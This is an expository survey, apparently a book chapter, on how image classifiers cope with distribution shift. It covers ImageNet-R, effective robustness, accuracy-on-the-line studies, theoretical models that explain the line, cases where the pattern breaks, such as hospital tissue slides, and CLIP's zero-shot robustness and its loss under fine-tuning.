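ImageNet's makers told their workers to accept only photographs, not paintings or drawings. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) collected the kinds of pictures ImageNet had left out. They searched Flickr for phrases such as "lighthouse cartoon", had Mechanical Turk workers choose the pictures that showed a lighthouse, and had graduate students check the result. The resulting test set, ImageNet-R (for "renditions"), has 30,000 pictures of 200 classes, in forms such as embroidery,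 tattoos, origami, toys and video-game graphics. ResNet-50's accuracy was 92.1% on ImageNet pictures of the same classes and 36.1% on ImageNet-R.

The set includes drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, an earlier collection that covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The researchers left out its mirrored duplicates, completely black images and "pirate ship" class, which contained the wrong pictures. Models that do well on one set generally do well on the other.

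ResNet-152's results on three of the new sets show how differently one network can fare:

| Test set | Pictures | Classes shared with ImageNet | ResNet-152 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | 50,000 (18,574 in shared classes) | 113 | 29 |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | 6 |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | 41 |

The ObjectNet results at least partly support the critics' warnings about new views and settings. The large drop in accuracy on renditions goes beyond what Marcus or Yuille and Liu had predicted.

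### Separating robustness from accuracy

By 2020 there were dozens of methods for making classifiers more robust, and their developers usually judged them by accuracy on a hard test set. Taori and colleagues used a simple example to show why this can mislead. Suppose one model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted test, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second model does better on the shifted test, but its accuracy drops 14 points between the two tests, compared with only 5 for the first. The first model is therefore more interesting if the aim is to find out what makes models withstand a shift.

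To put a number on this, one needs to know what score to expect on the shifted test from a model with a given standard score. Taori and colleagues took the expectation from 78 standard models, all trained on ImageNet alone and without any special method for robustness. They plotted each model's accuracy on the two tests and fitted a line through the points. In their notation, acc₁(f) is the accuracy of model *f* on the standard test, acc₂(f) is its accuracy on the shifted test, and β(x) is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a standard accuracy of x. The *effective robustness* of the model is

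ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

A model on the line has a ρ of zero, whatever its accuracy. Taori and colleagues gave no line for their example, so this calculation uses the one that Recht and colleagues fitted for ImageNetV2. For the model with 80% on the standard test, the line predicts 68.6% on the shifted test, so ρ is 75 − 68.6 = 6.4 points. For the model with 90%, it predicts 79.7%, so ρ is 76 − 79.7 = −3.7 points.

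A high ρ is not enough to make a method useful, because a method can raise ρ by lowering the standard score more than the shifted one. Taori and colleagues therefore defined a second quantity, *relative robustness*. If *f′* is the model that results from applying a method to *f*, then

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

This is the number of points that the method adds on the shifted test. The two measures can differ widely. One of the tests used short runs of nearly identical video frames, and counted a model as right only if it classified every frame in the run correctly. Versions of ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks (tiny changes to the pixels, computed to cause an error) had an average ρ of 4.3 points on this test, but an average τ of −8.5. They lost less accuracy than their standard accuracy would predict, but on average they still classified fewer runs correctly than the ordinary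 ResNet-50.

### Why the axes are stretched

Accuracy cannot rise above 100%, so equal steps in accuracy are not equally hard. Going from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of a model's errors, and going from 90% to 95% removes half of them. On ordinary graph paper, the line through the models tends to bend for this reason. Taori and colleagues straightened it by plotting the *logit* of each accuracy, where p is the accuracy as a fraction:

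logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

On this scale, the step from 50% to 55% is 0.20 and the step from 90% to 95% is 0.75. If a shift always lowered the logit by exactly 1, models with 50%, 80% and 95% accuracy on the standard test would get about 27%, 60% and 87% on the shifted one. Their losses of 23, 20 and 8 points look like three different effects on ordinary axes, but on logit axes the three models lie on one straight line.

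Other researchers use the *probit* scale, which does nearly the same thing with a bell curve. It replaces each accuracy with the point on the curve that has that share of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the centre, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Taori and colleagues chose the logit because it gave the straightest lines. They used the logit scale only to fit the line and still reported ρ in percentage points.

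### 204 models, 213 conditions

Besides the 78 standard models, the comparison included 86 that used a method intended to increase robustness and 30 trained on much more data than ImageNet contains. (The paper's own counts leave ten of the 204 models unaccounted for.) The models made about a billion predictions across the 213 test conditions, most of which were synthetic. Many came from ImageNet-C, which *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes as the ImageNet validation pictures with 15 kinds of damage, including blur, weather effects and digital corruption. Taori and colleagues added further kinds of damage, adversarial attacks and pictures repainted in artistic styles. The natural shifts were ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and four tests built from video frames, and an appendix added ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

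The standard models fell very close to a line when shifted accuracy was plotted against standard accuracy. Standard accuracy accounted for practically all the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2 (r² = 1.00) and 95% of it on ObjectNet. Eight years of new network designs, from AlexNet to EfficientNet, had raised both standard and shifted accuracy but hardly changed the relationship between them. This also explains the steady gap that Barbu and colleagues had noticed on ObjectNet.

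Training on synthetic damage improved accuracy on damaged pictures, though training on one kind, such as blur, often gave little protection against another. The benefit rarely carried over to natural shifts. For example, combining two methods called DeepAugment and AugMix raised ResNet-50's average accuracy on damaged pictures from 41.6% to 58.3%, but its effective robustness (ρ) on ImageNetV2 was −0.08. Among the non-standard models, effective robustness to damaged pictures had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and close to zero with that on ObjectNet. The correlation was higher for single video frames, at 0.5 to 0.6, perhaps because video frames are often blurred or compressed. Effective robustness to adversarial attacks had a correlation of −0.05 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

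Hendrycks and colleagues, who invented DeepAugment, disputed the general conclusion and argued that synthetic tests do predict something about real pictures. In the paper that introduced ImageNet-R, they reported that the same combination cut ResNet-50's error on renditions from 63.9% to 53.2%. They also collected 1,000 accidentally blurred photographs and found that protection against artificial blur helped with these too. Taori and colleagues then tested the DeepAugment models themselves and confirmed a ρ of 10 to 11 points on ImageNet-R, but found no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

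The two sets of results are consistent. Distorting the training pictures makes a network depend less on fine surface texture, which helps when the shift mainly affects texture, as with a cartoon or a blurred photograph, but doesn't help with a chair lying on its side. Hendrycks and colleagues found the same limit in their own data. When they trained networks on North American shopfronts and tested them on French ones, the error rate roughly doubled, and none of the methods they tried helped much. They concluded that no method they had evaluated consistently improved robustness.

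### More data, with small and uneven gains

Only one kind of intervention gave positive effective robustness on several natural shifts, and that was training on a larger and more varied collection. The gains on ImageNetV2 were small:

| Model | Extra training data | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ρ on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 11,000 classes from the full ImageNet collection | 76.2 | 2.1 |
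| ResNeXt-101 | 1 billion Instagram pictures | 85.1 | 1.5 |
| EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent) | 300 million pictures collected by Google | 88.3 | 1.1 |
| ResNet-101 | the same 300 million pictures | 79.2 | −0.23 |
| BiT-M ResNet-101x3 | about 14 million pictures in 21,000 ImageNet classes | 84.8 | −1.35 |

The largest ρ in the table is less impressive than it looks, because that ResNet-152 scores lower than the ordinary version on the standard test set and about the same on ImageNetV2. The accuracy of EfficientNet-L2, the most accurate model, dropped by 7.5 points, compared with the 8.6 points the line predicts.

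The amount of training data alone does not explain which models became more robust. Two models were trained on the same 300 million pictures, but one has an effective robustness (ρ) of 1.1 and the other slightly less than zero. They differ in size, design and how they used the pictures, so comparing them does not show which of these mattered. Taori and colleagues also trained models on smaller and smaller subsets of ImageNet, down to a thirty-second of its size, and separately cut the number of classes from 1,000 to 125. Accuracy fell each time, but the models stayed on the same line, so their effective robustness did not change. This fits the idea that variety is what matters, although the experiment could not rule out that extra data begins to help only beyond ImageNet's size.

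The gains were much larger on ImageNet-R, where the best models trained on web pictures had a ρ of up to 29.1 points, far more than DeepAugment achieved. But a billion Instagram pictures may well include cartoons, tattoos and toys, which ImageNet had deliberately excluded. Taori and colleagues asked the creators of the Instagram dataset how many such renditions it held, but had no answer by the time they published. If it held many, the models did well because they had seen these styles in training, not because they had learned to cope with unfamiliar ones. The effect was again uneven, since several models trained on 100 million Flickr pictures or on the full ImageNet collection had a ρ near or below zero.

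As of July 2020, the most promising remedy required several hundred times as many images as ImageNet contains and had closed about an eighth of the gap on ImageNetV2 in the most accurate model. Taori and colleagues concluded that larger datasets were bringing diminishing returns and that robustness on real data would "likely require new algorithmic ideas", along with a better understanding of how training data affects robustness. They based this forecast on 204 models that had learned from class labels, hashtags or other models' predictions, but not from captions.

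## Accuracy on the line: 3,000 models and the shifts that break the pattern

For most of the ImageNet models that Taori and colleagues compared, accuracy on the standard test largely predicted accuracy on a shifted one. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, checked whether this holds for other image collections and for classifiers that are not neural networks. They trained more than 3,000 models and ran about 100,000 tests. On most of the shifts they tried, out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy was close to a linear function of in-distribution (ID) accuracy when plotted on stretched axes. This pattern, known as *accuracy on the line*, broke down on a few shifts, most clearly on tissue slides from a hospital that was absent from the training data. Later studies found cases where models with higher ID accuracy did worse on the new images.

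### How closely the models follow the line

For each pair of sources, Miller and colleagues trained many models on images from one source, then tested each on held-out images from that source and on images from the other. They plotted the two accuracies on the probit scale and fitted a line. R² is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy the line explains, so an R² of 1 means a perfect fit.

| Training source | OOD test images | R² | Models |
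|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Camera traps, after pretraining on ImageNet | Other camera traps | 0.881 | 66 |
| Camera traps only | Other camera traps | 0.536 | 63 |

CINIC-10 has the same ten labels as CIFAR-10, but its images come from ImageNet. In the satellite task, the training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the OOD images from 2016 to 2018. A model's OOD score on this task is its accuracy in the part of the world where it does worst. In the camera-trap task, automatic cameras photograph passing animals. The OOD images come from cameras that supplied no training images, and they have different angles, lighting and backgrounds.

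The models included convolutional networks and much older methods, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a picture by looking up the most similar training pictures. On several shifts, the older methods lay on the same line as the modern networks, but further down.

Standard learning theory allows much more scatter. It guarantees only that a model's accuracies on the two sources differ by no more than some measure of the distance between those sources. If that distance is 0.3, a model with 90% ID accuracy could get anything from 60% to 100% on the new images.

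Even when R² is high, individual models can stray from the line by a few points, especially when the comparison includes very weak and very strong models. The fit is also much looser for the camera-trap results than for the rest, with the line leaving almost half of the variation unexplained for models without pretraining.

### More data of the same kind

Miller and colleagues then varied one thing at a time. They changed model size and training settings, tested networks after every pass through the data, and trained on random samples of 1% to 80% of CIFAR-10's training images. In each case the models stayed on the same line, with an R² of 0.99. A network trained on only 1% of the images was much worse on both test sets, but its OOD accuracy was about what the line predicts for its ID accuracy. The satellite images, the artificial fog and two other shifts gave the same result.

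For the kitchenware retailer, this would mean that training on ten times as many catalogue pictures also improves accuracy on customers' phone pictures, but by no more than any other change that raises catalogue accuracy by the same amount, such as using a better network.

The effect of scale therefore depends on where the added images come from. More images from one source move a model along the line, while images from other sources can move it off the line. When Miller and colleagues pretrained models on ImageNet and then fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10 or satellite images, accuracy rose on both the original and the shifted test data, but the models stayed on the same line. On camera traps, the pretrained models followed a different line. They suggested, without testing it, that this is because ImageNet shows objects from many viewpoints, which would help with a camera at a new angle but not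 with satellite images, which are all taken from directly overhead. If they are right, variety helps only when it covers what changes between the training and test data.

### Difficulty and skill

Recht and colleagues proposed an explanation for why thousands of different models lie on one line. They described each image by a single number for its difficulty, τ, and each model by a single number for its skill, s. The model classifies the image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve to the left of z. A model is right half the time when its skill equals the image's difficulty, and 84% of the time when its skill is greater by 1.

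Suppose the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean m and variance v. The model's accuracy on the whole set is then

accuracy = Φ((s − m) / √(1 + v))

The 1 under the root comes from the chance element in each answer, and v comes from the differences between images. The probit Φ⁻¹ undoes Φ, so the probit of the accuracy is (s − m)/√(1 + v), which is linear in s. Writing this for the old test set (1) and the new one (2), and eliminating s, gives

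Φ⁻¹(acc₂) = √((1 + v₁)/(1 + v₂)) × Φ⁻¹(acc₁) + (m₁ − m₂)/√(1 + v₂)

Skill no longer appears in the equation, so models of every skill level lie on the same line. The slope depends on how much difficulty varies within each set of images, and the offset depends on how much harder the new images are on average.

If both variances are 1 and the new images are harder by 0.5, the slope is 1 and the offset is −0.35. These values, picked to suit ImageNetV2, come close to the measured results for models that have little else in common:

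| Model | Old images (%) | New images, by the formula (%) | New images, measured (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors (a method older than deep networks) | 35.1 | 23.1 | 24.1 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 42.5 | 44.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 66.6 | 67.0 |
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.5 | 72.2 |

In the formula, the new images are harder by the same amount for all four models. AlexNet loses 14 points and PNASNet about 10, and this difference comes entirely from the stretched scale. A better model can therefore lose fewer points without being more robust.

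The explanation assumes that the same images are hard for all models, and that a model has the same skill on both test sets. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) gives it some support. It scored how confusing each image is to trained models, and found that a larger share of highly confusing images was a major source of the accuracy drop on out-of-distribution test sets. But it also found images that are confusing because of a specific feature, such as a sea background that models associate with ships. Such an image would be easy for a model that ignored the sea, so difficulty is not always the same for every model.

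Pretraining can break the second assumption. If a model has already seen many pictures like those in the new test set, it has more skill on that set than we would expect from its ID accuracy. The step that eliminates s then fails, and the model can end up above the line.

### Two shifted clouds

Miller and colleagues derived a line from quite different assumptions, which make the role of pretraining data more explicit. They imagined two classes of images as two round clouds of points in a space with d dimensions. The centres of the clouds are at μ and −μ, and σ measures how far the points spread around them. A linear classifier separates the clouds with a flat boundary through the midpoint, and training determines the direction θ in which the boundary faces. Its accuracy depends on how far the centres are from the boundary, compared with the spread:

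Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)

Here θ·μ is the dot product of the two directions and ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. The shift multiplies μ by α and the spread by γ. It also adds a displacement of size β in a random direction Δ, so the new centre is αμ + βΔ and the new spread is γσ. With these values in the formula,

Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) + (β/γσ) × θ·Δ/‖θ‖

The last term differs from model to model, but it is usually tiny. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen without knowledge of it. The theorem puts a limit on the term that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

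(β/γσ) × √(2 ln(2/δ) / d)

With β = 0.5, γ = σ = 1 and 100,000 dimensions, the limit at 95% probability is 0.004, which is less than a tenth of a percentage point for a model near 90%. With 100 dimensions, the limit would be 0.14, or nearly three points.

This leaves a line with slope α/γ. Suppose the shift reduces the distance between the centres to 0.7 of its old value and leaves the spread unchanged, so the slope is 0.7. A model with 95% ID accuracy has a probit of 1.645. Multiplying that by 0.7 gives 1.15, which corresponds to 87.5% accuracy on the new images. A model with 80% ID accuracy has a probit of 0.84, which becomes 0.59, or about 72%.

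Real photographs do not form two round clouds, and Miller and colleagues offered the theorem only as a starting point. Its line always passes through the point where accuracy is 50% on both tests, so it cannot fit a case like AlexNet, which scored above 50% on the old ImageNet images and below 50% on the new ones. The difficulty-and-skill model fits ImageNetV2 better because it has an offset.

The theorem is more useful for showing how different kinds of data affect accuracy. More images from the original source help training find μ, which raises ID accuracy and moves the model along the line. They contain no information about Δ, because the shift is independent of them, but pretraining images from other sources may contain some. If those images tilt θ towards Δ, the last term is no longer negligible. With the same values of β, γ and σ, an angle of 60 degrees between θ and Δ, instead of the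 usual 90, would add 0.25 to the probit. A model with 95% ID accuracy would then get 92% on the new images instead of 87.5%.

On the shifts where models follow the line most closely, Miller and colleagues knew of only one way for a model trained on ID images alone to move far from it, which was to guess at random on some of the images. If PNASNet guessed on half of them, it would get about 41% on the old ImageNet images and 36% on the new ones. That is nearly 8 points above the line by the difficulty formula, but the model would be useless.

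### An unfamiliar hospital, and two kinds of noise

Camelyon17 contains small tissue images from breast cancer patients, and the task is to decide whether an image contains tumour tissue. The OOD images come from a hospital that supplied no training images. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently, so the same tissue can look different. Models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new one.

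Neither averaging each model over ten training runs nor pretraining on ImageNet removed the scatter, but strong random alterations of the training images reduced it considerably. Part of the scatter may arise because images from the same slide resemble each other, so a test set with many thousands of images has far fewer distinct ones. When Miller and colleagues simulated this with CIFAR-10, reducing the variety of the test images spread out the OOD scores much more than reducing the variety of the training images did. Even so, a hospital could not predict from the 95% accuracy of one of these classifiers whether it would work there.

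Artificial noise also gave a weak fit. When Miller and colleagues added independent noise to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 test images, the line accounted for only 44% of the variation in accuracy. In photographs, neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so images differ mostly in broad patterns rather than fine grain. Pixel noise adds as much variation to each fine pattern as to each broad one. A classifier that relies on fine detail should therefore lose more accuracy than one that relies on broad shapes, even if both had the same ID accuracy. When Miller and colleagues used noise with the same mix of broad and fine patterns as the images themselves, the line accounted for 93% of the variation. The cloud theorem predicts this closer fit, because such noise increases the spread by the same factor in every direction.

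### When higher ID accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) report in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that the scatter on the hospital slides hides a trade-off. They started with ten versions of one network, DenseNet-121, that differed only in the random numbers used in training. They retrained each version's last layer from ten random starts, for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. Within nearly every version, more passes raised ID accuracy slightly and lowered accuracy on slides from the new hospital.

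The differences in ID accuracy were very small, so Teney and colleagues also trained 24,000 classifiers with a method that pushes them to rely on different features. These classifiers varied much more in ID accuracy. OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell, as if the classifiers had begun to specialise in the hospitals in their training data.

Earlier studies could easily have missed this trade-off. When Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary classifiers with ten passes and plotted all ten versions together, the trade-off disappeared and the plot showed a vertical streak of models with similar ID accuracy and very different OOD accuracy. Many studies also keep only the model with the best ID accuracy, which removes the models that would reveal a trade-off.

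They found inverse patterns, of varying strength, on four of five further datasets. One of the clearest was on Waterbirds, whose makers deliberately paired birds with misleading backgrounds, so it is weak evidence of how often such shifts occur in practice. The trade-off on the hospital slides can be avoided, since methods that build in more knowledge of the task have beaten both the highest ID accuracy and the highest OOD accuracy in the experiment.

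Teney and colleagues attribute the inverse pattern to features that are useful in one source and misleading in the other. If cows stand on grass in the training images and on sand in the new ones, while camels do the reverse, a classifier that relies on the background gains ID accuracy but loses OOD accuracy. The researchers argue that more training images from the same source would not help, because the biases "do not vanish."

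A spurious feature alone may not be enough to make ID and OOD accuracy inversely related. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), Sanyal, Hu and colleagues combined spurious features with wrong labels. In one experiment, they fine-tuned more than 400 networks on satellite images in which they had tied the type of object to the region of the world, and in some runs they corrupted the training labels with a probability of one half. Among networks that had memorised all the training labels, including the wrong ones, ID and OOD accuracy were inversely related. With clean labels the relation was positive, despite the spurious feature. It was also positive, though weaker, when training stopped before the networks had memorised the wrong labels. Handwritten digits with misleading colours gave a similar result, with a positive relation at low rates of label noise and a negative one at high rates.

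Under the proposed mechanism, a network can memorise a mislabelled image only by using irrelevant details, because the object itself indicates a different label. Using those details does little harm on familiar images but can cause errors on images from a new source. A larger dataset with the same error rate contains more wrong labels to memorise. In a simulation with linear classifiers and noisy labels, Sanyal and colleagues found that more data raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy.

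This is the only result here where more data of the same kind does harm, but it comes from a simulation that corrupts labels with a probability of one half, which is extreme. In the recent recheck of ImageNet's validation images, about 12% of the labels were judged wrong. Ordinary ImageNet models are trained on imperfect labels, and their accuracy on ImageNetV2 still rises with their accuracy on ImageNet.

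### Whether a test set with a line can detect spurious features

Many test sets show a rising line, which is odd if spurious features are as common as the critics thought. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the test sets. They derived conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on a spurious feature, and proved that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. The related paper *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives the main idea, which is that the link between the feature and the label must reverse or become sufficiently weak in the new images.

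Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) uses lung X-rays to illustrate the problem. A network trained to detect collapsed lungs learned to look for the chest tube that doctors insert after the diagnosis. If patients at a second hospital have the same tubes, the network will do well there too, and the test will not expose the fault. But it would fail on untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis. Salaudeen and colleagues found that accuracy still falls on the line for most standard OOD test sets, which makes them unsuitable for exposing such faults.

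The argument is sound within its limits, but it doesn't show that the line is an illusion. Researchers collected ImageNetV2 and the satellite images to learn how models cope with a new source, and on those test sets the results did follow the line. Choosing only test sets where results don't follow a line would also overstate how often spurious features cause failure in ordinary use.

Even when ID and OOD accuracy rise together across a full test set, they can be negatively correlated on part of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded which OOD images each model got right, then used a program to search for the subset where ID accuracy predicted OOD accuracy worst. Across 71,433 chest X-rays from a hospital system outside the training data, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy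 was 0.86, but on a subset of 55,000 it was −0.60. On pictures from an unfamiliar camera trap, the overall correlation was 0.89, but it was −0.77 on a subset of 1,000 that included infrared shots and animals partly out of view.

A search for bad subsets will always find something, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images with one group of models and measured the correlation with another. The X-ray result held even when the two groups had different types of network. Random subsets kept a strong positive correlation. Subsets of the most often misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so the selected images are not just the hardest ones. But the selected subsets varied a lot in size, and on a set of sketches the inverse pattern covered only about 6% of the images.

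A correlation of −0.60 also does not measure how much accuracy the better models lose. For overall accuracy to rise while accuracy on 77% of the X-rays falls, accuracy on the other 23% must rise more than three times as fast as it falls on the 77%. A small decline on the larger subset would be enough to produce the negative correlation. It is also unclear what the selected X-rays have in common, so a hospital could not use this result to tell which of its patients are at risk. One group of lung-lining conditions was somewhat more frequent among them (68% against 61%), but automatic descriptions of the subsets in other collections were unreliable.

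### A predictable loss and a collapse

Yuille and Liu warned that networks with good benchmark results may fail badly on images from elsewhere. For the shifts where the line holds, it is strong evidence against one version of this worry, that better scores reflect habits that are useless outside the benchmark. Across very different classifiers, whatever raised ID accuracy also raised OOD accuracy on those shifts.

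A tight line does not mean that the loss will be small. ObjectNet also has a fairly tight line, yet all six models that Barbu and colleagues tested on it lost 40 to 45 points. Drawing the line for a new source also requires collecting labelled images from it and testing several models on them. For the hospital slides, such a test would have shown that there was no reliable line.

By the difficulty formula, a classifier trained on more data of the same kind would need 97.7% accuracy on the old ImageNet images to reach 95% on ImageNetV2. About 12% of the old labels are wrong, so a model could score that high only by reproducing many of the labelling errors. To improve much further on the new images, ImageNet classifiers would have to rise above the line, and the theory and the camera-trap results both suggest that this requires training on images from other sources.

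## CLIP: classifying images without ImageNet training

In January 2021, OpenAI announced CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images from the web and their accompanying text. Its best version matched the ImageNet accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-101 without using any of ImageNet's labelled training examples. On shifted test sets, it was far more accurate than ImageNet-trained models with similar ImageNet accuracy, an advantage called effective robustness. Further training on ImageNet raised its ImageNet accuracy by nine points but removed most of this advantage. Researchers soon found a way to recover much of it, and newer models combine high ImageNet accuracy with high effective robustness.

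### Matching pictures with captions

CLIP has two networks. The image network turns a picture into a list of several hundred numbers, called a vector, and the text network turns a phrase into a vector of the same length. CLIP measures the similarity of a picture and a phrase by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

At each step of training, the computer takes a batch of 32,768 pictures with their texts and calculates the similarity of every picture to every text. The task is to match each picture to its own text. Here is a batch of three, with invented numbers:

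| | "my new mug" | "soup in a blue bowl" | "grandma's teapot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of the mug | **0.28** | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Picture of the bowl | 0.24 | **0.29** | 0.23 |
| Picture of the teapot | 0.27 | 0.22 | **0.28** |

The computer multiplies the similarities by a scale factor *t*, which training also adjusts, and converts each row into probabilities. If *t* is 100, the mug picture has an 84% probability of belonging to its own caption, 4% for the bowl caption and 11% for the teapot caption. The same calculation down the first column gives the mug caption a 72% probability of belonging to its own picture, because the teapot picture is a close rival. With sᵢⱼ for the similarity of picture *i* to text *j*, and N for the number of pairs in the batch, the error that training reduces is

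loss = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ ln( e^(t·sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(t·sᵢⱼ) ) + ln( e^(t·sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(t·sⱼᵢ) ) ]

The first logarithm measures how well the model picks the right text for each picture, and the second measures how well it picks the right picture for each text. The loss falls when the numbers on the diagonal rise relative to the others in their row and column. Nobody has to draw up a list of classes or pay workers to label the pictures.

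To use CLIP as a classifier, the kitchenware retailer would run one phrase per class, such as "a photo of a mug", through the text network. For each new picture, CLIP picks the phrase whose vector is most similar to the picture's vector. CLIP's developers averaged the vectors of many phrasings for each class. These class vectors serve as the last layer of an ordinary classifier, but they are computed from words instead of learned from labelled pictures.

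According to OpenAI's *CLIP*, the post that announced the model, a group at Facebook's research lab tried a similar idea in 2016 with 30 million Flickr photographs and reached 11.5% on ImageNet. CLIP reached 76.2%. Much of the difference came from scale, which two design choices made practical. In early experiments, matching pictures to texts was 4 to 10 times as efficient as training a network to produce the text. Using a vision transformer, a type of network that processes a picture as a set of patches, gave a further threefold gain in efficiency. Training the best model still took two weeks on 256 graphics processors, with 32 passes through the collection.

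### Equal on ImageNet, far apart elsewhere

CLIP's developers compared their best model with a ResNet-101 that had trained on ImageNet and had the same accuracy there:

| Test set | ResNet-101 (%) | CLIP, zero-shot (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3 | 70.1 | 5.8 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7 | 77.1 | 74.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7 | 88.9 | 51.2 |
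| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 | 35.0 |

CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy across these five shifted sets and two tests made from video frames.

The line for ImageNetV2 gives the effective robustness. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, fitted it as

logit(new accuracy) = 0.9225 × logit(old accuracy) − 0.4896

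An old accuracy of 76.2% has a logit of 1.164, so the right-hand side is 0.584, which corresponds to 64.2%. The ResNet-101 is almost exactly on the line. CLIP's effective robustness is 70.1 − 64.2 = 5.9 points, nearly three times the largest value that Taori and colleagues listed for a model trained on extra data.

Some of the other differences exaggerate CLIP's advantage. ImageNet-A contains only pictures that ResNet-50 got wrong, so ResNet-101, a deeper version of the same network, was almost certain to score very low. CLIP's ObjectNet score depends slightly on which class names are used. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) reports 72.3% with ObjectNet's own names and 70.0% with ImageNet's names for the same objects. On ImageNetV2, which has neither problem, CLIP's accuracy fell by 6.1 points and ResNet-101's by 11.9.

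Comparing models of equal ImageNet accuracy also hides a practical cost, because CLIP's ImageNet accuracy was low for its size. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, paired smaller CLIP models with ordinary classifiers of the same design. For the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the results were:

| Test set | Ordinary ViT-B/16 (%) | CLIP ViT-B/16 (%) |
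|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 84.2 | 66.9 |
| ImageNetV2 | 74.1 | 62.5 |
| ObjectNet | 51.1 | 53.5 |
| ImageNet-A | 50.6 | 49.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 50.9 | 77.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 38.1 | 48.5 |

CLIP loses far less accuracy than the ordinary model between ImageNet and the shifted sets, so its effective robustness is high. But CLIP is much more accurate than the ordinary model only on drawings and other renditions. The ordinary model is an unusually strong baseline, since 84.2% accuracy is high for this design without more pretraining data than ImageNet provides.

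The term "zero-shot" is also slightly too strong for CLIP. Its developers repeatedly checked its accuracy on full validation sets while designing it, so those results could have influenced the design. Wang and colleagues also suspect that some test pictures were already in CLIP's web training data.

### Nine points on ImageNet, and a loss elsewhere

OpenAI suggested that training on a benchmark inflates an ordinary classifier's score, much as studying only the questions from past exams inflates a student's grade. A model that never trained on the benchmark lacks this advantage, so its score should be a better guide to its performance elsewhere.

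To test this, CLIP's developers kept the image network fixed and trained a new last layer on ImageNet's labelled pictures. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, about three years' progress at the field's usual pace. It also rose by 5.8 points on ImageNetV2, but fell by 1.9 on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R. The average over all seven shifted tests fell slightly.

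A model can lose its effective robustness even when its accuracy on the new pictures improves, as CLIP did on ImageNetV2. CLIP's accuracy there rose by 5.8 points to 75.9%. But the line predicts 75.8% for a model with 85.4% on ImageNet, which is 11.6 points higher than its earlier prediction for CLIP. CLIP's effective robustness on ImageNetV2 therefore fell from 5.9 points to 0.1. On ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, its accuracy also fell.

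The result fits the exam analogy, but it does not show what the new layer had learned. It may have picked up spurious features of ImageNet's photographs, or ImageNet's labelling habits, which ImageNetV2 shares but a set of drawings does not. CLIP's developers wrote that they had no confident answer. They did find that CLIP lost robustness gradually. With a few labelled pictures per class, it was still above the line, and its advantage shrank as they added more. It needed 16 pictures per class to get back to its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, and at that point it was less robust than the zero-shot version. By contrast, five people asked to identify 37 breeds of cat and dog averaged 54% without examples and 76% after seeing one picture of each breed.

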